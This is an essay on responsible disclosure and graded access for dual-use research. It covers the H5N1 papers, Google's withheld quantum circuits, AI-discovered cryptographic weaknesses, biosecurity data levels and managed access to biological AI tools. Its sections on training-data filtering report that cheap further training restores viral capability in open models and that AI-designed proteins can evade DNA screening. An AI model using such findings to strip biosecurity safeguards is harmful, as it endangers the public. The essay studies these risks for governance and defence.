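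In Kapoor and colleagues' method, the analyst first identifies a specific threat. The analyst then assesses the risk and the defences that existed without open models, the evidence that open models add to the risk, and how easily people could defend against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They saw little evidence of added risk from open models in the automated discovery of software flaws, but clear evidence of it in the making of fake sexual images of real people.

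It is reasonable to ask for a comparison with what is already available, and both trials of AI help for novices in biology included a group with only the internet for this reason. But the baseline shifts, because each release becomes part of what is "already available" when someone assesses the next. If ten publications each raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, they would together multiply it by about 2.6, although no single one would look alarming. Shevlane and Dafoe had also warned against letting a paper's small incremental contribution settle whether to publish it.

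Taken too far, the argument that small disclosures accumulate would justify suppressing almost anything, since nearly every useful paper adds a little to what an attacker could know. A single author who withholds one of ten related papers also achieves very little if the other nine appear. Accumulation is therefore mainly a reason for journals, companies and funders to set a common rule for a whole line of work. They could compare that work with what was available on a fixed date, so that the baseline doesn't rise with every publication.

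A fixed baseline date does not account for what attackers have since obtained elsewhere, which withholding cannot take back. An assessor therefore needs to compare a new paper with what attackers have today to see what withholding it could still prevent, and to compare the whole line of work with the fixed baseline to see whether the policy that allowed it was a mistake.

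## Publishing a finding and withholding the method

Researchers who fear misuse can publish their findings and withhold the method, which is known as redacted publication. This works only if the findings are useful without the method and the method stays secret long enough to matter. The best-known attempts, which concern bird flu, quantum computing and the cryptography that protects the internet, all ran into problems.

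### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by the end of 2011 more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections had died. Almost all those infected had caught it from birds, and scientists disagreed about whether the virus could ever spread easily between people. Two teams tried to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects.

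Fouchier described the Rotterdam result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. By then the Rotterdam team had sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team had sent one to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions, including that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. It advised them to leave out the methods and other details, such as the genetic changes responsible, that would let someone repeat the experiments.

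Some readers had good reason to see the missing details. Laboratories that monitor flu in poultry would want to know which changes to look for, and vaccine researchers would want to test their vaccines against viruses with those changes. The board therefore wanted the government to find a way to share the full papers with people who needed them, and *Science* made its cooperation depend heavily on such an arrangement.

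Nobody managed to create a system for sharing the withheld methods with approved readers. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, check applicants in dozens of countries and keep the text secret after hundreds of people had read it. US law made this harder. Export controls exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, so sharing a deliberately restricted paper with foreign readers might have required licences, and freedom of information law might have forced an agency to release its copy. The system could also have been unfair to the countries that had shared the viruses used in the experiments, which came from outbreaks in South-East Asia, because those countries might have had to ask an American gatekeeper for the results.

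In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, many of them flu scientists. They preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and reversed its advice. All 18 members who voted supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 of the 18 supported publishing Fouchier's.

The revised papers explained the danger more clearly. Many people had not understood from the first accounts that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Most members no longer thought the text would immediately help someone cause harm. They had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help with monitoring, and they worried that redaction would discourage countries from sharing samples and data.

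Only some of these reasons concern whether the details were dangerous. The lack of a safe way to share them, for example, would have been just as much of a problem if the papers had contained complete instructions for causing a pandemic. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, after Fouchier had obtained an export licence from the Dutch government. That year the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled an inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 for laboratories to watch for, the kind of use that redaction would have hindered. But such a list helps only where someone quickly analyses viruses from sick poultry, and many of the affected countries could not do that at the time. No misuse of the papers has come to light since, which is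 only mildly reassuring because few people have the skill and facilities to misuse them.

No redacted version ever appeared, so we can't tell from this episode how long redaction would have kept the method secret. But the plan to redact came very late. Co-authors, editors and reviewers had already read the papers, and a conference audience had heard about part of the work. Setting up a secure system for sharing papers across dozens of countries takes longer than reviewing two papers, so someone would have had to start on it before the experiments began.

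### Google's proof without the circuits

Elliptic curve cryptography protects much of the web's traffic and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a public key and a secret one, and today's computers would take far too long to calculate the secret key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. No such machine exists yet, but organisations deciding when to replace their encryption want to know how large it would have to be.

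In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026), two of Google's quantum research leaders, reported that their team had worked out the attack as two alternative quantum circuits, or sequences of elementary operations. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum information) and 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations. The other needs fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million such operations. Babbush and Neven estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could run either circuit in a few minutes.

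Google published these figures but not the circuits. The main improvement came from a Google researcher, Craig Gidney, who had published similar improvements before because defenders plan around the resources an attack requires. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls meeting objections to publishing this time. Gidney thinks a code-breaking quantum computer is unlikely within a few years, but puts the chance above 10%. If one did arrive soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption in time. Publishing the circuits could then help attackers more than defenders.

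The compromise was a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who can't tell them apart. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly. Someone who is guessing has an even chance each time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is about one in a million. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Google's proof replaced this questioning with a computation that outsiders could check with software.

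The proof established that Google had circuits of the stated size for adding two points on the curve. The full attack repeats this step 28 times, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). The proof did not cover the claim about 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about future hardware, but other specialists could redo that part of the estimate from the size of the circuits. Readers therefore had to trust little besides the proof's software. In April the security firm Trail of Bits used flaws in that software to forge a proof of a circuit that needed impossibly few resources, and Google fixed the flaws.

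Another reason Babbush and Neven wanted a proof was that an estimate anyone can check is harder to confuse with a rumour. The value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence, so an attacker could do damage just by spreading a frightening estimate that had no basis.

The circuits stayed secret for about two months. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published comparable circuits with the code. By Ivezic's figures, they need about 1.5% more logical qubits than Google's but about 10% fewer resource-intensive operations.

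### Why Gidney changed course

Schrottenloher had worked from the Google team's own earlier papers. One of them, about a different quantum algorithm, explained a more efficient way to do a calculation that both algorithms need. Gidney admits that the team knew this when it published the proof, and that it had not expected the secret to last the year.

Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish such work openly, partly for reasons that would apply even if the earlier papers had not given the idea away. Announcing a solution but withholding it attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on one question by a hundred, and Google's paper has already prompted a public contest to design better circuits. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who as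 a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Another worry is that a proof shows criminals and hostile states whom they could threaten to get the method.

We can't tell from one case how much each of these reasons contributed. Schrottenloher was already a leading specialist and had co-written another paper that year on running the same attack with very few qubits. Schrottenloher might have matched Google without any publicity, in which case withholding the circuits would have failed even if Google had announced nothing. Gidney's post is also one researcher's opinion, while Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to copy the zero-knowledge approach.

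The failure did little harm. Attackers could do nothing with the circuits in June because they had no machine to run them on. Defenders had known since March that they should move faster, and Babbush and Neven pointed them to Google's own deadline of 2029 for replacing vulnerable encryption. Ivezic, whose consultancy sells help with such replacements, thinks security teams can plan more confidently now that anyone can inspect the circuits. That is probably true, but the estimate barely changed. Two months of secrecy seem to have taken a fair amount of effort and protected nobody.

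### Full publication in July

Cryptographers usually publish their attacks. Designers publish an algorithm, invite others to break it, and come to trust it when those attempts fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) followed this custom. Researchers had used the company's Mythos Preview model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

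HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model found an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from an expected 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. However, the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

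The AES result is much further from practical use. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with only seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it still requires the victim to encrypt an impossibly large number of messages chosen by the attacker.

Anthropic published both methods in full, with working code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. It had notified HAWK's designers in June and given advance copies to the US government and industry partners.

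Readers can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing that it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so readers have to check the argument itself, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Readers could not check a result like this if the method were withheld.

The decision to publish was easy because no product used HAWK and the AES attack endangered nobody's data. Anthropic acknowledged that later findings might be different and asked how researchers should react if a model broke a system in everyday use. On 30 November it published another finding in full, a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind newer encryption. By then it reportedly also had a finding that endangered a system in everyday use.

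### The unnamed weaknesses of December

*The New York Times* reported that Anthropic had known since at least October of a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography, and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the report and adds that an attacker would not need a quantum computer. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI described the discoveries as separate. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's researchers worked without seeing Anthropic's method. But if they had heard that there was something to find, the case would support Gidney's point that this knowledge alone can be enough for others to find it. The companies are withholding the exact timeline, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's researchers had heard.

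The public learned of the discoveries gradually. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and advises on protecting American ones, told the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. This newer encryption is based on mathematics that should resist quantum computers. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the NSA's explanation that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use. The NSA did not name the systems.

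The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because a flaw can be serious even if few people can yet exploit it. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. Babbush and Neven had warned in March that claims nobody could check might do this kind of damage.

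The joint statement was partly meant to reassure people. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

By then outsiders had worked out the likely target. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the day of the NSA's warning, that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, points to a clue in the NSA's advice, which accepted two larger curves as a temporary measure but left out P-256, one of the most common curves. The later *Times* report that the flaw affects a "weaker version" of elliptic curve cryptography fits this reading, though neither the companies nor the NSA has confirmed it.

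This problem is hard to avoid, because advice about what to replace tells an attacker where to look. Officials could have hidden the target by telling everyone to replace everything. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, came close to doing this after a briefing he could not share in full. He told organisations to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older system, could be at risk (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, nobody had broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Such broad advice conceals the flaw better, but defenders who follow it may spend scarce time on systems that could have waited.

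### Acting on the conclusion alone

On 3 December Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, if their keys use P-256. Visitors to a site that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google mentioned "increased urgency" but did not explain it.

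The change is large but manageable. Hurst (2026) reports in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on an authority that uses P-256, and that nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline anyway. Most site owners can therefore get a suitable replacement at an ordinary renewal. The authorities have much more to do, some of it within two weeks of the announcement.

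Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made much the same decision as Google to move away from P-256, although nobody had told it what the discoveries were and it was guessing at their severity. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post, quotes two Mozilla cryptographers, who were assuming a substantial advance against at least one widely used system. They thought well-funded states might already pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets.

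Browser makers could act without knowing the method because a replacement was ready. Engineers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and that preparation also works against a flaw that AI found. If the new standards had shared the flaw, a warning without details would have left defenders with little they could do.

Other systems will take longer to change. Hurst found P-256 in 16 of the 19 root certificates behind caller identification in the United States and in 21 of the 24 behind mobile driver's licences. Caller ID will need new certificates, and every phone carrier's equipment will also have to support a second type of signature. The organisation that manages the internet's central address directory plans to create the directory's first P-256 key about six weeks after Chrome's deadline, under a plan made before the NSA's warning.

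The operators of these systems need to know how severe the flaw is. If forging a signature costs a few thousand dollars, they should rebuild their networks at once, but if it takes a government's computing budget, caller ID can probably wait for a planned upgrade. Publishing a rough cost for the attack, as Google did in March, would help operators decide without revealing how the attack works. Attackers could also use the figure to judge whether the attack was worth pursuing.

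### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have good reason to believe that the announced weakness is real. The HAWK attack shows that a model could find a serious flaw that human reviewers had missed. Anthropic and OpenAI also now plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and Google will warn its users when websites don't comply. So many companies probably wouldn't take such expensive steps if they thought the weakness was imaginary.

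However, this evidence mostly concerns what the companies believe. Some may be relying on the same briefing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several separate investigations would be. Outsiders can't confirm which algorithms are weak, how much computing power an attack requires or how many people know the method. Press accounts also differ. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, while the sources that Tangermann relays considered the threat more than theoretical.

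The NSA is also an awkward organisation to trust. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that it had deliberately weakened a standard for generating random numbers, which the US standards agency later withdrew. This time it is advising people to adopt stronger encryption, and Valsorda, who works outside the government, agrees that they should move quickly.

The companies could offer better evidence without revealing the method. If the attack takes little enough computation to run, they could recover the secret key for a public test puzzle that nobody else has solved. If it takes too much, they might be able to prove part of their claim in zero knowledge, as Google did. Either step would confirm the target and attract more people to the problem. But many people already suspect what the target is, so confirmation would reveal less now than it would have on 1 December.

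### The request to pause

On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's account of the report, the agency wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the AI companies for a pause, but could not establish whether all of them complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

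int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It is unclear from the report whether the instruction was a response to the NSA or OpenAI's own precaution.

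The agency has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In a statement that Tangermann quotes, it denied "slowing down advances in technology" and described its work with the companies as collaboration. The agency did not quite deny asking for a pause, since officials could regard a short halt to one kind of research as part of the collaboration. In their joint statement, the companies do not mention a pause, and they defend testing models for cryptographic ability.

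It also cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that cryptography became strong through open inquiry and repeated attack, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would leave adversaries free to find the same flaws. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

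Her distinction between research and disclosure is useful, and the December case mostly supports it. If the companies had never looked for the weakness, certificate authorities would still be issuing P-256 certificates without a deadline, and a hostile state might have found the flaw first.

On the other hand, work that has not been done cannot be stolen. A pause can also gain time if rivals are behind, but it is uncertain how much time, since OpenAI apparently matched Anthropic's result within about a month and downloadable models are not far behind closed ones.

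Whether a halt makes sense depends largely on which research it would stop. Once defenders have decided to abandon an algorithm, work that reduces the resources needed to attack it helps them very little and gives a thief something more valuable to steal. Testing the post-quantum standards is far more useful, because everyone is now moving to them and a flaw found in 2030 would be much harder to repair. A narrow halt to work on attacking algorithms that are being retired seems sensible. A general pause on AI cryptography research would also stop testing of the new standards, and the press reports do not make clear which the NSA wanted.

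### How long the secrets could last

Google's secret was unusually easy to rediscover. The main idea was already in print, the published figures gave rivals an exact target, and a specialist needed no rare equipment to reach it. The December method is probably harder to find, at least if finding it requires a model as capable as the unreleased ones that did. But the advice of 2 December narrowed the search to a few curves, and more people will have such models within months. Theft or a careless insider could also expose the method sooner.

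The H5N1 details might have been harder to rediscover than either, because someone would have had to repeat dangerous and difficult laboratory work. But they were more likely to leak, because dozens of people had seen them before anyone proposed hiding them, and the laboratories that needed them were spread around the world.

These laboratories could do little with the conclusion alone. The possibility that H5N1 could become transmissible is a reason to stockpile vaccine, but knowing of it isn't enough to identify which virus samples should cause alarm. An engineer, by contrast, replaces P-256 in the same way whatever is wrong with it. Withholding a method is therefore much more likely to help when the remedy doesn't depend on the details. In the exposure model, secrecy then barely delays the defence, so even a few months of it can be worthwhile.

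Defenders still have to finish their work before the method becomes public. Chrome's deadline gave the web about 15 weeks, and the December method may well stay secret that long. But the P-256 root certificates for US caller ID are valid until 2035 or later, and it is unsafe to assume the method will stay secret until then.

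## Graded access to data, tools and results

The plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed partly because nobody could get the missing methods safely to the laboratories that needed them. Graded access, also called tiered, managed or structured access, is a way to do that. It gives people different levels of access to data, tools or results according to risk.

### Lending a tool without giving it away

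*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) brought graded access into the debate about publishing AI research, which had mostly been about which information to release and which to withhold. Shevlane pointed out that a trained model is a tool as well as a piece of information. Its developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people use it over the internet, with limits on what they can do.

Releasing a model with a part missing doesn't achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot, and the file was useless to everyone else. Shevlane concluded that no amount of partial disclosure would let someone use a dual-use technology only for good. That conclusion fits software well but is too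 strong for some findings. Browser makers, for example, acted on the December cryptography warning without knowing the method.

A developer who hosts a model has to limit who may use it and for what. The developer also has to stop users from removing those limits, for example by retraining the model, or from building a copy without them. OpenAI did both with its language model GPT-3. It kept the model on its own servers, sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it banned and those it would consider case by case, and could block customers who broke the rules. Shevlane does not count the staged release of the earlier GPT-2 as structured access, because people who downloaded a version could change it freely.

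### From classification to review

A university team might build a model to design gene therapy carriers that avoid the immunity some patients already have. Doctors would welcome the model, but the same ability to avoid immunity would be dangerous in a pathogen.

The team first classifies each part of its work separately, because the paper describing the results may be harmless even if the trained model is not. It then checks who is asking for access and why, and sets conditions of use. It may let an applicant send requests to a hosted copy of the model, cap the number of requests and forbid any use outside the stated project. Someone who needs the model file would sign an agreement not to pass it on.

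During the work, the team logs requests so that it can notice an account that suddenly makes thousands of them or asks about an unrelated virus. The team also reviews its decisions, and can close an account after a breach, tighten the rules if the model turns out to be more capable than expected, or open the model to everyone once the danger has passed.

People restrict access for several reasons, and an arrangement that serves one may do little for the others. The most familiar reason is to reduce the number of people able to misuse something. Restricting access works against strangers who would fail a check on their identity or purpose, but it works badly against insiders. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, they were sent by a US Army biodefense scientist with better credentials than most applicants would have.

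Developers can also restrict access to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. The restriction can be temporary, and it is useful only if the chosen organisations can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

Graded access can also let outsiders check a claim that is too dangerous to publish in full, but the developer then has to admit people it might not choose. A company that shows a model only to friendly partners limits misuse but gives the public little more reason to believe its claims about the model.

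A developer can withdraw a hosted tool overnight, which is a reason to start with narrow access even when nobody is sure the danger is real.

### Five levels for biological data

A biological AI model depends heavily on the data it learns from, so one option is to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data. Despite the similar name, they are unrelated to the safety levels of biology laboratories.

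| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access | Logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify leaked copies |
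| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use | Secure research environment, decoy data |
| 4 | What makes variants more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity, in virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would bring their software to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. OpenSAFELY already does this for health records in England. Training a large AI model this way would be much more expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform for small laboratories. They also acknowledge that hidden marks may not survive editing, and that it may be impossible to keep data unreadable even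 to the people who work with it.

The proposal covers only newly created data. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would set the rules. Unlike the 2026 US policy on hazardous biology, these rules would also apply to privately funded researchers.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, although Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls. Jassi Pannu, who helped write the framework, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have the data, "but we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

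The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to predict it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach improves enough, restricting the laboratory measurements at levels 3 and 4 would achieve much less, and they would have to revise the scheme.

### Training a model without the dangerous data

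Some developers already leave dangerous data out of training. The open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. Both models then did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether someone could undo the exclusion. They trained Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect people, then tested it on 12 others. Its score for predicting the next part of a sequence improved from 3.83 to 3.55 (lower is better). A comparison model trained on viruses that infect only bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained models was not statistically significant.

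The researchers also tested how well the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. That virus was not in any of the models' training data. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, which would score 0.5, while the version retrained on harmful viruses scored 0.59. A specialised tool scored 0.8. So the retraining gave Evo 2 some worrying ability, but less than an existing tool had. The study tested only prediction and did not have the model design anything.

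Nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 on the full data, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability came back. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) by training their own models on data with and without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

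Excluding viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on those proteins more in larger models. One test compared predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 without viral data. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The loss was therefore specific to viral proteins, though most of it was on retroviruses and some other virus families showed almost none.

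However, further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model. This figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, but most relevant protein data are public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and studied a single type of model. Their tests also measure how well the models predict, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the danger of misuse.

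They also found that removing one virus family's data mostly harmed performance on that family, because the models didn't compensate with what they learned about other families. This is encouraging for Bloomfield and colleagues, since a developer's decision to exclude data might have a lasting effect if the data were also hard to obtain elsewhere. But the rules would have to cover every family that matters, and they would come too late for data already online.

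Both research teams restricted their own results. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the filtered data and the code for retraining. Black and colleagues left some details out of their methods section and offer their code on "reasonable request", which is in effect a small access scheme in which they decide who qualifies.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice tasks of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit its hacking ability, while keeping its general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On the company's test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the removal.

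Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%. The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The effect was probably small because finding and exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the removal did bring K3.1 Pro below a model people could already download. But if every company aims to stay just below the best open rival, a single company that ignores this practice can raise the limit for all of them.

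Excluding data therefore delays misuse of a downloadable model and deters people with little skill, but it doesn't stop a competent person who has the data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reaches much the same conclusion and warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, which would reduce the skill required.

### Access to biological tools

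A developer can also control access to the finished model. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote a scheme for this, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The scheme has four risk levels, and at every level above the lowest it restricts downloading a model more tightly than using a hosted copy.

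| Risk | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many kinds of sequence, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene therapy carriers that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
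| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory results | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

An "identifiable, legitimate" user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user must also give stronger proof of identity, perhaps on a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer checks the plans and may look at grant documents or contact a colleague of the applicant. Synthetic DNA suppliers often ask for more before filling a risky order, because they supply a physical material.

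Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a similar three-tier system, modelled on banks' checks on their customers. They think screening a biological model's inputs and outputs works poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Checking the person avoids this difficulty, but a reviewer then has to judge intentions, which are also hard to predict.

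The weakest part of NTI's scheme is probably the second level, where someone with an institutional email address could download a general model and make it more dangerous by retraining it on data the developer had left out. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers forbid people to remove built-in safeguards, but a licence can't physically stop anyone. A hosted copy is much safer because the developer can refuse requests to retrain it on pathogen data, or check the data first.

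Developers would also assign the risk levels themselves, often without a biosecurity expert to help. As a rule of thumb, Carter and Butchello suggest a higher level for a tool that uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. They call this a starting point and expect practice to improve as developers compare experiences.

Smaller teams have trouble paying for managed access. A national laboratory already has computers, lawyers and staff who vet collaborators, but a university group may lose the one person who ran its access system when a contract ends. Academics also have little incentive to build access systems. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees have only recently learned to value open software and mostly wouldn't give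 the same credit for a managed release. NTI proposes that funders pay for hosting and shared platforms. That would reduce the cost, but promotion committees would still have to change what they reward.

### Vetted users of general models

AI companies now restrict some of their most capable models in a similar way. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), the research centre CSET's notice of a *TIME* article, gives Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for biological research, as examples from April 2026. The concerns were misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

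In September OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to "trusted testers", according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. This allows finer control than releasing or withholding the whole model, because most customers get the model without its most dangerous abilities. It depends on safeguards that can distinguish requests for those abilities from other requests, and OpenAI warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

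Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its restrictions in the same week. Its updated Mythos and Fable models intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity. Customers had complained about refusals, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer that hosts its model can correct an excessive restriction within months, but it can also loosen a justified one under commercial pressure.

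The companies choose whom to trust. Axios does not say who qualifies as one of OpenAI's trusted testers. A small security firm would need to know whether a company registration, a record of reporting flaws or a personal contact would help it qualify. NTI's published checks are more useful here, although they are only suggestions.

Monitoring also raises a privacy problem. Anthropic initially required business customers to let it store their data so it could monitor for misuse. In September it introduced a system that monitors safety without storing the data, similar to one OpenAI had recently previewed. Companies that handle confidential work are more likely to accept monitoring on those terms, but investigators may have less to examine after an incident.

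### The Paraphrase Project

In 2025 Microsoft and its partners used graded access for a sensitive scientific result, much as the H5N1 advisers had wanted in 2011. In the Paraphrase Project, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. They found that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that the software did not detect them reliably (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). They worked with four DNA companies to develop and deploy patches, which greatly improved detection. A technical report on the problem dates from October 2023, about two years before the paper appeared in *Science*.

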